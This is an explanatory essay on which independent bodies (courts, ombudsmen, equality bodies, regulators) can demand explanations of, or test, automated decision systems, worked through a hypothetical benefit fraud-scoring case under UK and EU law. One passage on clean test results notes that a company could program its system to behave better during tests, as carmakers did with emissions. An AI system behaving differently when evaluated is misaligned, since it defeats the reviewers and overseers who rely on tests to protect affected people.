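# Rights of independent bodies to obtain explanations of automated decisions

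## Automated decisions, explanations and the bodies that review them

Public authorities, employers and lenders use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a benefit, a job or a loan. When someone disputes such a decision, a court, an ombudsman, a regulator or another independent institution may have to judge it, and often cannot do so without finding out how the software reached its result. Many legal systems give these institutions some power to ask for that information. The powers vary widely, and legislatures wrote many of them with human decision-makers in mind.

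In a hypothetical case, Ms A receives housing benefit from her city. The city buys fraud-risk scores from a private company, whose software compares data about each claimant with data about past fraud cases. Ms A's score is high, so the city selects her for investigation. A caseworker signs the papers, and the city suspends her benefit. The city's letter to her mentions doubts about her entitlement but not the score. Real cases resemble hers. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) counts welfare fraud detection systems in Amsterdam and the UK among recent AI systems that fell short of standards of fairness.

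The suspension is an automated decision, a decision about a person that software produces, alone or with an official or employee who acts on its output. The company is the provider, because it develops the system and supplies it under its own name. The city is the deployer, because it uses the system to make or support decisions. "Operator" covers both where the difference does not matter. A reviewing body is any institution independent of the operator that examines decisions or systems.

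### Software alone, or an official who signs

Data protection law often gives people the strongest protections when software makes a decision alone. A recent example is Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Parliament added the article through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and it has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. It covers decisions made with "no meaningful human involvement" that are based at least partly on personal data and have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The organisation responsible must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

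Stopping someone's housing benefit has a legal effect, so whether Ms A can use Article 22C depends on what the caseworker did before signing. In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, says that for human involvement to be meaningful, the person should review the decision while they can still change it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. They should do this in every case, so spot checks are not enough, and designing the system does not count. In one of the ICO's examples, a manager reviews the records of an automated clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness, which is meaningful involvement. If a system works out entitlement to a benefit by profiling and nobody reviews the result, the decision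 is solely automated.

Ms A's case could go either way, depending on how the caseworker made the decision. If the caseworker reads her file, checks the tenancy and the household, and sometimes clears people with high scores, the decision falls outside Article 22C, however much the score influenced it. If the caseworker sees only the score and signs whenever it is high, the decision is solely automated despite the signature. The Act also requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which helps Ms A because a fraud-risk score is profiling. But she would have difficulty proving how the caseworker worked, because the city holds any records that would show it.

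Organisations also have some choice about whether their decisions count as solely automated. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes two options for employers: accept that their decisions are solely automated and apply the safeguards, or make sure that a person is meaningfully involved. The second option is an improvement if the person contributes to the decision. If they don't, the safeguards still apply, but someone has to discover that the human involvement is nominal. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

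Where Article 22C applies, the ICO interprets it generously. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), it takes "information about decisions" to mean an account of the particular outcome, including the factors that contributed to it and whether data from a third party influenced it. A general privacy notice would not be enough. The organisation must act on a request for human intervention within a month, or within three if the case is complex. This intervention comes after the decision, which still counts as solely automated. The ICO's guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Courts will have to take the planned statutory code into account.

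A person whose case falls outside Article 22C can still rely on other law. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that English administrative law already requires officials to make reasonable inquiries before deciding, and that when AI materially influences the decision, these inquiries should cover the system's suitability and reliability. That duty concerns what the official knew, so it does not give Ms A an explanation of her score.

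### Four things a reviewing body might ask for

"Explanation" can mean several things, so a body that asks for one may receive another. The table lists four kinds of explanation a body might request and shows what each would contain in Ms A's case.

| Object of the request | What it would contain for Ms A | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the decision | The rule that allows the city to suspend benefit, and the facts that satisfy the rule in the caseworker's view | The city |
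| Explanation of this result | Her number and the threshold for investigation; the data the software used about her and their origin; the items that raised her number, and by how much | The company, and in part the city |
| Explanation of the whole system | The purpose of the score; the kinds of data and model; the past cases on which the company trained it; its error rates, including those for different groups; the instructions to caseworkers | The company, except for the instructions |
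| Evaluation access | The ability to run her file again with one item changed, to score a sample of other claimants, or to inspect the training data and code | The company |

Reasons are the legal justification that a decision-maker gives. They may be legally sound and still have little to do with what caused the software to produce its result. For example, the caseworker might write that Ms A failed to report a change in her household, even though the city looked at her household only because of her score, which was high because she had moved twice in a year.

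An explanation, in the stricter sense, is an account of how a system or one of its results came about, detailed enough for the recipient to judge whether it was lawful and correct. The distinction between explaining a system and explaining a result comes from *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. They add that an operator can describe how a system works before it has decided anything, but can normally explain a particular decision only afterwards.

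Neither kind of explanation replaces the other. Ms A could learn from an explanation of her own result that the company had the wrong address for her, but not whether the software generally gives higher scores to foreign-born tenants, because that is a pattern across many results.

Evaluation access is the ability to test a system, by running it or by examining its data, code or model, instead of relying on the operator's account. For example, the EU's AI Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the national regulators that enforce it full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems, where their tasks require it. They can obtain source code only on a reasoned request, when they need it to assess whether the system conforms to the Act's requirements and other tests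 have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

The last column of the table is important for Ms A. A body with power over only the city can demand the reasons, but the city may never have received the rest from the company.

### The reviewing bodies

Courts settle legal disputes, and their judgments bind the parties. A person with a sufficient stake can bring a claim, usually within a time limit and at some expense. A court that reviews an authority's decision normally considers whether the decision was lawful and does not decide the case afresh.

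Tribunals are specialised bodies that hear appeals in one field, such as social security or immigration, under simpler procedures than courts use. The person who received the decision can appeal, and the ruling binds the authority. Many tribunals can replace the decision with their own, so a tribunal might find that Ms A qualifies for her benefit without examining the score.

An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints about public administration. Members of the public can usually complain free of charge, often after complaining to the authority itself. An ombudsman can usually recommend a remedy but not order one.

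An equality body is a public institution with a legal mandate to promote equal treatment and help victims of discrimination. People who suspect discrimination can ask it for advice or support. Some equality bodies can issue binding decisions, while others give opinions or take cases to court.

National human rights institutions, often called human rights commissions, are state-funded but independent bodies with a legal mandate to protect human rights. They investigate problems beyond individual cases and advise governments, and many also accept complaints from individuals. Their findings are generally recommendations. In the EU, a state may list its equality body or human rights commission under Article 77 of the AI Act, which lets that body obtain documentation about high-risk AI systems through the regulator that enforces the Act.

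Regulators supervise a field of law and can usually bind those they supervise. Anyone can complain to a data protection authority about the use of their own data. According to the government paper *ICO and Redress*, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can demand information, carry out assessments, order changes and impose penalties. Penalties can be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to the EU's rules on automated decisions. But a complaint does not always lead to an investigation. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) describes a threat of legal action against the ICO for allegedly ignoring thousands of complaints.

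Market surveillance authorities are the national regulators that enforce the AI Act against providers and deployers. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to them. They can order an operator to correct a system or withdraw it from the market, but they do not decide whether the city owes Ms A her benefit.

### The individual's own right

Ms A may also ask for an explanation herself. If her city is in the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR gives her a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if she has explicitly consented, or if the law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A city would normally rely on the last exception, so Ms A's safeguards would depend on the authorising law. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask whether such decision-making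 is taking place and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the decision-making.

Scholars disagreed early on about whether these provisions contain a right to explanation. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, wrote that the GDPR would effectively create one, letting people ask why an algorithm had made a decision about them. They relied on the phrase about the logic involved, which also appears in the notification duties in Articles 13 and 14. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that someone could tell, for instance, whether a model is less likely to recommend a loan for a member of a minority.

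Wachter and colleagues replied that the binding text contains no right to an explanation. For decisions based on contract or consent, Article 22(3) lists human intervention and the chance to express a view and contest the decision, but not an explanation. The words "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. Because an earlier draft had included the right, they inferred that the legislators had dropped it on purpose. They accepted that Article 15 entitles people to learn how a system works in general, which they called a "right to be informed". They added that even a true right to explanation would cover only solely automated decisions with serious effects.

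Their reading of Article 22 is hard to fault. Their narrow reading of Article 15 is harder to defend since the EU's Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The limit to solely automated decisions remains, but the same court softened it in *SCHUFA* (2023), where it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, Ms A could argue that the company's score was the real decision and the caseworker's signature a formality.

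Article 86 of the AI Act avoids that argument because it also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI ..." (quoted in Douglas) and of the main elements of the decision. This would at least force the city to disclose that it used a score, but it does not clearly entitle Ms A to learn how the software weighed each item about her.

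She might not be able to rely on it yet. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, and the city could object that its score only picks people for investigation. Timing could also be a problem. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, the EU did not postpone Article 86 when it postponed other provisions in July 2026, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, and a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then. For systems already in use by that date, providers and deployers serving public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant design change brings the system under the Act sooner.

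## Why an institution, and not only the affected person, should have the right

Even a well-drafted individual right would leave Ms A with a lot to do. She would have to find out that a score existed, ask about it, understand the answer and work out whether it was true. The argument for giving an institution a right of its own, which it could use whether or not she had used hers, runs as follows:

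1. People affected by a decision must be able to contest it.
2. Contesting it often requires knowing how the system works.
3. Individuals usually lack the time, skill and comparison data to use that knowledge.
4. Some defects, such as discrimination, appear only across many cases.
5. An institution can receive secret material that an individual cannot.
6. So some institution should have its own right to ask.

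### Contesting a decision after the fact

Challenges like Ms A's may be a poor way of dealing with faulty software, though few people deny that she should be able to challenge the suspension. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, point out that a remedy based on explanation often comes too late for the person who uses it. They want more work before deployment, such as the impact assessments that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data.

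Prevention can't catch everything, though, because even a good system makes mistakes. Suppose the city investigates everyone whose estimated probability of fraud is above 60%. If the estimates are accurate, nearly four in ten of the people it investigates could still be innocent. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe this as inductive risk. Whoever sets a threshold accepts in advance that some decisions will be wrong, and the people affected by those decisions need a way to contest them.

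### What a challenge requires

Sometimes Ms A can win without knowing anything about the software, for example before a tribunal that decides her entitlement afresh. *No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) accepts that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but considers such cases "too rare and scattered" to support a right. This is a better argument against an individual right than against an institutional one. A body that handles thousands of complaints will meet the rare cases regularly, and it need not use its power in the others.

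Karlan and Kugelberg also object that advocates of explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable public policies. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives two reasons for treating software differently. A lawyer can cross-examine an official but not a program, and a program repeats the same treatment across thousands of cases. Both are reasons to let someone examine the software itself rather than only hear an account of it.

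A more technical objection is that explanations prove little. Freiesleben and colleagues examined three standard methods. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result, such as "if you had moved house once instead of twice, you would not have been selected". LIME scores many slightly altered copies of a person's file and fits a simple formula to the results to estimate which items raise or lower the score. Anchors looks for a few facts that are enough to determine the result for similar files.

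Suppose one of these methods shows that a longer tenancy raised Ms A's score, which seems absurd to her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if she is right, the conflict between her intuition and the explanation shows only that the model is wrong somewhere among files similar to hers. Most models are wrong somewhere, so the city could accept the finding and keep its decision.

They identify three kinds of evidence that would justify a reversal by the decision-maker's own standards:

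- The data about the person were wrong, and the correct data would have changed the result.
- Facts that the software never considered show that its prediction was wrong.
- Equally good models disagree about the person.

The last kind of evidence comes from training the model again many times by the same process, while varying choices that the data do not settle, such as the random starting point. If 70 out of 100 such models would select Ms A and 30 would clear her, at least 30 are wrong, whichever answer is right. If the data about her are correct and the city has no reason to think its own model is better than the rest, its model has at least about a 30% chance of being wrong about her. Ms A could collect the first two kinds of evidence herself if she knew which data the software used, but she could not retrain the company's model.

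Explanations can still give grounds for reviewing a decision, even when they are not enough to overturn it. Huang and Grote (2026) draw this distinction in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. An absurd factor in Ms A's score is a good reason to review the decision, even if it is not enough to restore her benefit. So the second premise holds if "knowing how the system works" includes knowing what data went in and what result different data would have produced.

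Some critics would rather change the software than review it. Taylor's *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023) argues that the explanations people have reason to want may be impossible to extract from automated systems. Metikoš's *A Procedural Sedative* (2025) favours simple models for high-stakes decisions, because people can follow their workings directly, whereas different explanations of the same opaque model can contradict each other. Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015) says that financial transactions too complex to explain to outsiders may be too complex to allow.

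Simple models would still need someone to review them, though the review would be faster and more reliable. A scoring sheet that adds ten points for every house move is easy to read, but it can still contain the wrong address for Ms A or count heavily against foreign-born tenants. A city that can get similar accuracy from a simple model has little excuse for buying an opaque one, but a ban on opaque systems would also need a body with the power to find out which systems were opaque.

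### What people can do with an explanation

Data protection law already lets people request the data that organisations hold about them. Edwards and Veale report that these requests take so much time and persistence that mainly journalists and insiders use them effectively. They expected even fewer people to use a right to explanation. The rule on automated decisions that preceded Article 22 of the GDPR remained a "dead letter", according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right that few people can use makes it seem that the problem has been dealt with.

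Recent scholars disagree on how far better explanations would help. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, agree that access to data does little for people who cannot interpret it, but think clear, structured explanations could restore some of their power. Metikoš is more pessimistic. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice required explanations that a lay person can understand, and excluded the mathematical formula and other technical material. Metikoš objects that operators, who have an interest in calming people down, will therefore write and select the explanations themselves, and that the GDPR does not guarantee accurate ones. Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, surveyed cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU and concluded that the AI Act's right, like the GDPR's, leaves many legal questions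 unanswered.

An operator can also mislead people without saying anything false. Many counterfactual explanations can be true of the same decision. Huang and Grote discuss the risk of "explanation hacking", where the operator gives only the explanations that suit it. The city could truthfully tell Ms A that she would have been cleared with one fewer house move, and leave out that she would also have been cleared if she had been born in the country.

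Stewart gives figures from 168 legal cases in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. Challengers with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 finished cases, while those without it succeeded in one of 11. Among challengers with access, the quality of the explanation they had received made almost no difference to the outcome. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access lost. Government agencies and well-funded public interest groups had access in all 85 of their finished cases.

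These figures fit the claim that institutions can manage what individuals struggle to do, but they don't prove it. As Stewart acknowledges, lawyers turn away cases they cannot prove, and the strength of a case may explain both why the challengers obtained the evidence and why they won. A single researcher also coded all the cases. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. That rule alone would put some of the stronger cases in the group with access.

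Stewart proposes a right for individuals to run up to 50 queries on a test version of the system, changing items in their own file to see what happens, without needing a lawyer. Huang and Grote also propose a limited number of queries. This would help many people, but Huang and Grote note that changing an applicant's race alone, or sex alone, might make no difference while changing both reverses the result. A thorough test therefore has to cover combinations, and testing every combination of six yes-or-no characteristics would take 63 queries, more than Stewart would allow. For fraud detection, Stewart would give access only through licensed representatives, so Ms A would still need an intermediary.

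An institution's right could displace the individual's. A government might refuse to answer Ms A because a regulator has already examined the system, even if the regulator never looks at her case. Edwards and Veale describe data protection authorities as severely underfunded and short of technical staff, and Britain's has been accused, as mentioned earlier, of ignoring thousands of complaints. But people's difficulty in using a right is no reason to take it away. The law can give the institution a right in addition to Ms A's, and the institution may first learn of a problem from her questions.

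Under Article 80 of the GDPR, Ms A can already authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on her behalf, and member states may let such organisations complain without anyone's authorisation. Edwards and Veale think these organisations could become effective watchdogs, but would struggle to do so without access to the training data, inputs, outputs and models, which Article 80 does not give them.

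### Defects that appear only across many cases

Most biased software is biased by accident, according to Edwards and Veale, and the bias may become visible only when someone looks at all the people the software affects. If Ms A learns that her two house moves raised her score, that reason sounds neutral. But if foreign-born tenants in her city move more often than others for reasons unrelated to fraud, the software will select them more often, and she cannot see this from her own file.

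Stewart's comparison of two American cases illustrates how an agency can detect problems that an affected person cannot. In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* (2023), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law could compare results across job applicants, and the comparison showed that a company's hiring software systematically rejected older people. The company settled for $365,000. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant could neither verify the risk score used in his sentencing nor compare his treatment with that of similar defendants, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the score to be used.

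If the software uses country of birth as an input, and changing only that would have cleared Ms A, her case is evidence of discrimination without any statistics. Huang and Grote argue that she should be able to rely on this evidence even if other changes would also have cleared her. But if the software instead uses house moves or postcodes that correlate with country of birth, there is no such input to change, and the pattern shows up only in a comparison of groups.

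Evidence about a group may not settle an individual's case, since a system can treat a group badly without changing every member's result. Stewart observes that an applicant cannot overturn a rejection by citing an overall disparity of 3%. A body that finds the software biased against foreign-born tenants would still have to examine how the software treated Ms A.

A body might also test the software, find nothing wrong and give people false confidence. Edwards and Veale describe this problem with privacy seals, certificates that companies display to show that they handle data properly. The organisations that issued the seals depended on their members' fees and were reluctant to punish those members. TrustE, one of the largest, had a long history of overlooking major data breaches or imposing only token penalties. A publicly funded body does not have this conflict of interest, but it can still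 miss a real difference if it tests too few cases. Stewart adds that a company could program its system to behave better during tests, as carmakers did with emissions.

These are reasons to interpret a clean result cautiously. If the body publishes which version it tested, how many cases it used and how large a disparity it could have missed, others can judge how far to trust the result. Unannounced tests make cheating harder. A clean result should never prevent Ms A from bringing her own complaint, because it is weak evidence about whether her file contains errors.

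### Secret material

The company may regard its model as a trade secret, and the city may fear that claimants who know what raises a score will learn to avoid detection. In *Beyond Innovation and Competition*, Pasquale (2010) proposed "qualified transparency" for a similar problem with search engines and internet providers, which meant showing the secrets only to the responsible regulators. Pasquale took seriously Google's claim that publishing its ranking method would help spammers. The proposal drew on the American court that reviews secret surveillance, and on the independent experts whom judges sometimes appoint to hear trade secrets and report only their conclusions. Parties to a dispute could put specific questions to a neutral expert panel. Ms A's tribunal, for instance, could ask whether her postcode had raised her score and get an answer without seeing the formula.

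Pasquale notes that courts sometimes disclose secret material to a party's lawyers on condition that they don't pass it on. But this requires the affected person to have a lawyer and a lawsuit, while a permanent body can set up secure arrangements once and use them for every case. Edwards and Veale suggest depositories for models and data, similar to the secure rooms where statistics offices let researchers analyse sensitive records.

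The public then has to trust the reviewer. Pasquale quotes the legal scholar David Levine, who wrote about secret voting-machine software and found it "dubious" that a body controlled or appointed by the government could adequately protect the public. The worry is greater in Ms A's case, because the operator is a public authority and the reviewer might depend on the same government for its budget. The problem would be smaller if the reviewer were independent, published its conclusions and could be challenged in court, but outsiders still could not check the secret part themselves. Qualified transparency is therefore better than no access, but worse than openness wherever the operator has no good reason for secrecy.

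Confidential review can also be slow. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an operator that claims a trade secret can have a data protection authority or court decide how much to disclose. Metikoš points out that these institutions are already overloaded, so the procedure gives operators an easy way to delay. An institution's legal ability to receive trade secrets helps Ms A little unless its staff also have time to review them.

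### The cost of answering several bodies

Ms A's case could interest an ombudsman, an equality body, a data protection authority and the regulator that enforces the AI Act. If each has its own right to ask, a small city could receive four requests about the same score, with different forms and deadlines. In *The Black Box Society*, Pasquale admits that accountability takes time and money, and that companies would probably pass the expense on to the public.

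Part of the burden comes from duplication, which the bodies can reduce by sharing documents and test results where the law allows. They can also send technical questions to the company that supplies the software. If 40 cities buy the same software, one test of the model can serve all 40, and each city only has to explain its own threshold and how its caseworkers use the score. A small operator may still have a fair complaint about a request that no case or suspicion prompted, which is a reason to limit when a body may ask and to choose carefully which bodies qualify.

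### Explanation or testing

The need to contest decisions supports a right to explanation. To dispute Ms A's suspension properly, a person has to know which data the software used about her, what raised her score and what the caseworker did with that score. An explanation helps only if someone can judge it, and people often lack the time and skill to do so, which is a reason to give the right to an institution as well.

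Affected people lack data about other cases, but this supports only a right to test the software, not a right to an explanation, because even a perfect explanation of Ms A's score would not include anyone else's. Similarly, to measure how often the software selects foreign-born tenants, a body needs results for many claimants but does not need to know how the model calculates them. An institution's ability to keep secrets is no reason to prefer one right over the other, but it weakens a common excuse for refusing both.

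A body that can only demand explanations cannot check whether the operator's answers are true. Tests alone might show that a single house move changed the outcome for Ms A, but not why the company treats moving house as a sign of fraud, or whether the caseworker looked at anything besides the score.

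## Which bodies should qualify

Because the power to demand explanations and test software can expose secrets and burden operators, legislators need a way to decide who should have it. The reasons for giving this power to an institution suggest four tests:

- Independence: neither the operator nor the government that buys, runs or promotes the system can instruct the body, dismiss its leaders or cut its budget because of what it finds, and the body does not profit from a particular result.
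- Mandate: a law gives the body a task, such as deciding a case or investigating a complaint, and the body needs the information for that task.
- Competence: the body can judge whether the answer is complete and correct, using its own staff or experts it chooses, while the result can still help the people affected.
- Confidentiality and accountability: the law penalises leaks by the body's staff, and requires the body to publish its conclusions with reasons and answer for them to a court or parliament.

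A qualifying body should be independent of the operator, because a body under the operator's control would add nothing to the operator's own account. It should also have a relevant mandate, since otherwise any public office could send the operator questions about its software. It needs enough expertise to judge the answer, or it has to take the operator's word for it. If it reviews secret material, it also has to give outsiders grounds for trusting it.

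A body should have its own right to explanations only if it is independent and has a suitable mandate. Limited technical competence or weak confidentiality should not disqualify it, because money, experts and secure rooms can make up for both. If a lack of technical staff disqualified a body, a government could shield its software from review by underfunding the reviewer. The body should therefore have the right from the start, but receive the most sensitive material only once it can protect and assess it.

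### The existing standards

International standards already cover much of this. The UN General Assembly's *National institutions for the promotion and protection of human rights* (1993), usually called the Paris Principles, covers human rights commissions. The Venice Commission's *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019), or Venice Principles, covers ombudsmen. The Venice Commission advises the Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, on constitutional matters. Neither set of principles is legally binding.

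Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which sets the fair-trial standard for courts, binds states and entitles people to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. Article 26 of the newer Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature, would require each state that joins to have bodies that oversee compliance.

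| Test | Paris Principles | Venice Principles | Fair-trial standard | Framework Convention, Article 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Fixed terms; own staff and premises; government members only advise | No instructions from any authority; removal only on grounds listed in law | Appointment, tenure and other safeguards protect judges from outside pressure | Bodies work independently and impartially |
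| Mandate | As broad as possible, in a constitution or statute | Maladministration and human rights, at all levels of public administration | Deciding the dispute before the court | Overseeing compliance with the treaty |
| Competence | Adequate funding | Sufficient staff, whom the ombudsman can recruit | Power to examine the relevant facts and law | Necessary powers, expertise and resources |
| Confidentiality and accountability | Freedom to publicise opinions | Public report to parliament at least once a year; codes of ethics | Public hearings, with exceptions; judgments with reasons | No specific rule |

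A body can be independent while receiving public money, as judges and ombudsmen do, provided the payer cannot retaliate for an unwelcome finding. The Venice Principles rule out cutting an ombudsman's budget during the financial year unless other state institutions face the same cut. They also recommend a single term of at least seven years, and in any case one longer than the appointer's own term. If Ms A's city council appoints a local ombudsman for four years and can decline to reappoint them, the ombudsman has a reason to judge the city's software leniently.

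Both sets of principles support strong powers. A human rights commission should be able to obtain any information and documents it needs to assess matters within its remit. An ombudsman should have a "legally enforceable right to unrestricted access" to relevant documents and databases, including confidential ones, and be able to demand written explanations from officials and authorities. Ms A's ombudsman could therefore require the caseworker to explain the suspension in writing. But the company's engineers are not officials, and the Venice Principles only entitle the ombudsman to request the co-operation of other people and organisations. The principles extend the ombudsman's remit to private companies that provide public services, but the company could object that it only sells scores to the city.

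The standards are weakest on confidentiality and technical skill. The Venice Principles give ombudsmen access to confidential files but barely address how ombudsmen should protect them. A company that has to hand over its model could reasonably want stronger protection than a code of ethics. Only the Framework Convention requires expertise for overseeing AI. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), this includes knowledge of human rights and "technical knowledge and proficiency". None of these standards sets a minimum staff size or budget, so a government can claim to comply while providing very little of either.

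While states were negotiating the Convention, ENNHRI and Equinet, networks representing more than 60 human rights institutions and equality bodies, insisted that only real powers and adequate resources could guarantee independence (*Joint ENNHRI-Equinet Statement to the Council of Europe Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The final text mentions powers and resources but lets states choose the oversight bodies. Article 14, on remedies, requires states to ensure that relevant information reaches "bodies authorised to access that information" but does not specify which bodies those are. An ombudsman with no right of access under national law would therefore not get one from the Convention alone.

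The Convention is not in force in any case. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. A Council of Europe leaflet (2026) lists 21 signatories, including all the G7 countries, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The EU is not a member state, so it does not count towards the three. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten* showed no other ratification at the start of September, so the Convention cannot take effect before January 2027. The EU has also declared that it will apply the Convention to private companies through the AI Act, so its ratification probably gives reviewing bodies no new powers over the company that scored Ms A.

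### Bodies that pass some tests and fail others

Suppose the regulator that enforces the AI Act is a department of the economics ministry, which also subsidises AI companies and encourages cities to buy their software. The Framework Convention might accept this arrangement. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, oversight bodies need "functional" independence, which a body within government can have if it is sufficiently distant from the relevant politicians and officials. A statute could create some distance by forbidding the minister to intervene in individual cases and protecting the regulator's head from dismissal.

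Even so, the regulator's staff would know which findings would embarrass their ministry. This conflict of interest does not justify removing their enforcement powers, because the regulator will still catch some faulty products. But it should not be the only body with access or be able to block the others. Blocking is a concern under Article 77 of the AI Act, where an equality body or ombudsman may depend on the regulator to obtain documents.

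An equality body that is suing the city is independent of it but not neutral. It does not need to be neutral as long as a court or someone else impartial decides the case. Without the power to demand the city's documents, the body might have no evidence at all. The city could object that it has no similar power in return, but prosecutors and competition authorities have the same advantage over their opponents. A fair compromise would let the equality body use this power before it sues and require it to ask the court for evidence afterwards. It should also have to hand over any test results that help the city.

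An auditor paid by the company fails the independence test, however skilled. The company can choose a lenient auditor, limit what the auditor examines and hire someone else the next year. Privacy seals had the same conflict of interest. The auditor's report may still be useful evidence, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report suggests giving independent auditors access to AI systems as part of testing. The company could fund the audit without controlling the result by paying a fixed fee to a reviewing body, which would choose the auditor and decide what to test. The reviewing body would then hold the right to an explanation, and the auditor would act as its expert.

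Parliamentary committees are harder to classify. They can question ministers in public, but the governing party often has a majority on them. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, oversight bodies should keep their distance from both the legislature and the executive. Confidential information is also hard to protect, because many countries shield members from legal action over what they say in parliament, even when they reveal something confidential. But committees usually examine policy and spending, and they rarely need personal files or source code for that. A committee should be able to find out what the score cost, how often it is wrong and why the ministry recommended it. Ms A's file should go to a body that handles individual cases.

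A trade union might represent the caseworkers, who may want to know whether the city monitors how often they disagree with the score. The union is independent of the city, but it answers to its members, and its mandate normally comes from them rather than from a law that makes it responsible for the public. It might understandably publicise a fault in the software and keep quiet about its members' mistakes. The Paris Principles give unions a more suitable role, listing them among the groups that should have a voice in a human rights commission and among those that may bring complaints to one. The union could then ask the commission to investigate without receiving the company's secrets itself. Employment law can also entitle the union to information about software that affects its members' work, but that right would not cover Ms A's benefit.

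If a judge uses an AI tool to summarise the documents in Ms A's case, the court remains independent as long as the judge reads the important evidence and makes the decision. This would not be true if the tool came from the company that produced her score, because the company would have a commercial relationship with the court and its software would influence how the judge saw the evidence about its own product. In that case, the court should tell the parties about the tool and use another one, or none.

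Someone also has to be able to examine the court's software. Under the Venice Principles, an ombudsman can look only at the efficiency and administration of the courts, so a complaint that software distorted a judgment would have to go to a higher court. Similar questions arise when other reviewers use software themselves. *The Code of Good Practice for Ombudsmen Institutions*, published in October 2026 by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, concerns ombudsmen's own use of technological systems.

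### Who supplies the expertise

In remarks at the UN, Nadine Mailloux, president of the International Ombudsman Institute, described a woman who loses her benefits through an opaque decision that may have come from an algorithm, and whose protecting institution "exists only on paper". Even a body with a perfect mandate can be this ineffective if nobody on its staff can understand the answers it receives.

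The expertise a body needs depends on its request. A lawyer can assess the city's reasons for suspending Ms A's benefit. An investigator with no technical training can compare the data behind her score with her tenancy agreement and notice that the address is wrong. Finding out whether the software treats foreign-born tenants worse takes a statistician, and retraining the model to see whether equally good versions give her different scores takes engineers and suitable computers. A body without technical staff can therefore use its power immediately for the simpler requests, which may be enough to restore Ms A's benefit.

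The other bodies can organise the expertise in several ways. In-house specialists get to know the systems that come up repeatedly and can warn colleagues when an answer avoids the question. But they are expensive, and a small ombudsman's office may not have enough work for them. A court can instead appoint an expert for a single case, which avoids the cost of permanent staff and can bring in very specific knowledge. Both parties can question the expert, which makes mistakes easier to catch. But finding an expert takes time, many of the best candidates work for companies that sell similar software, and the court may lose what the expert learned about the system when the case ends.

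Several bodies can share one technical unit. If ten small bodies each have four cases a year that require testing, none can keep an engineer busy, but together their 40 cases could occupy a small team. France has had such a unit since 2020, a centre of expertise on digital regulation called PEReN. Its data scientists help regulators and government departments examine online platforms.

PEReN works under the authority of ministers. This matters little when a regulator needs help with a foreign video platform, but it would matter a great deal if an ombudsman wanted to test a fraud-scoring tool that a French ministry had bought. A unit that tests public-sector software needs the same protection from instructions as the bodies it serves. It also needs a rule for choosing between requests, so that a large regulator's urgent cases do not always come before those of a small equality body. The law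 also has to let the bodies pass secret material to the unit, whose staff should face the same penalties for leaks as the bodies' own staff.

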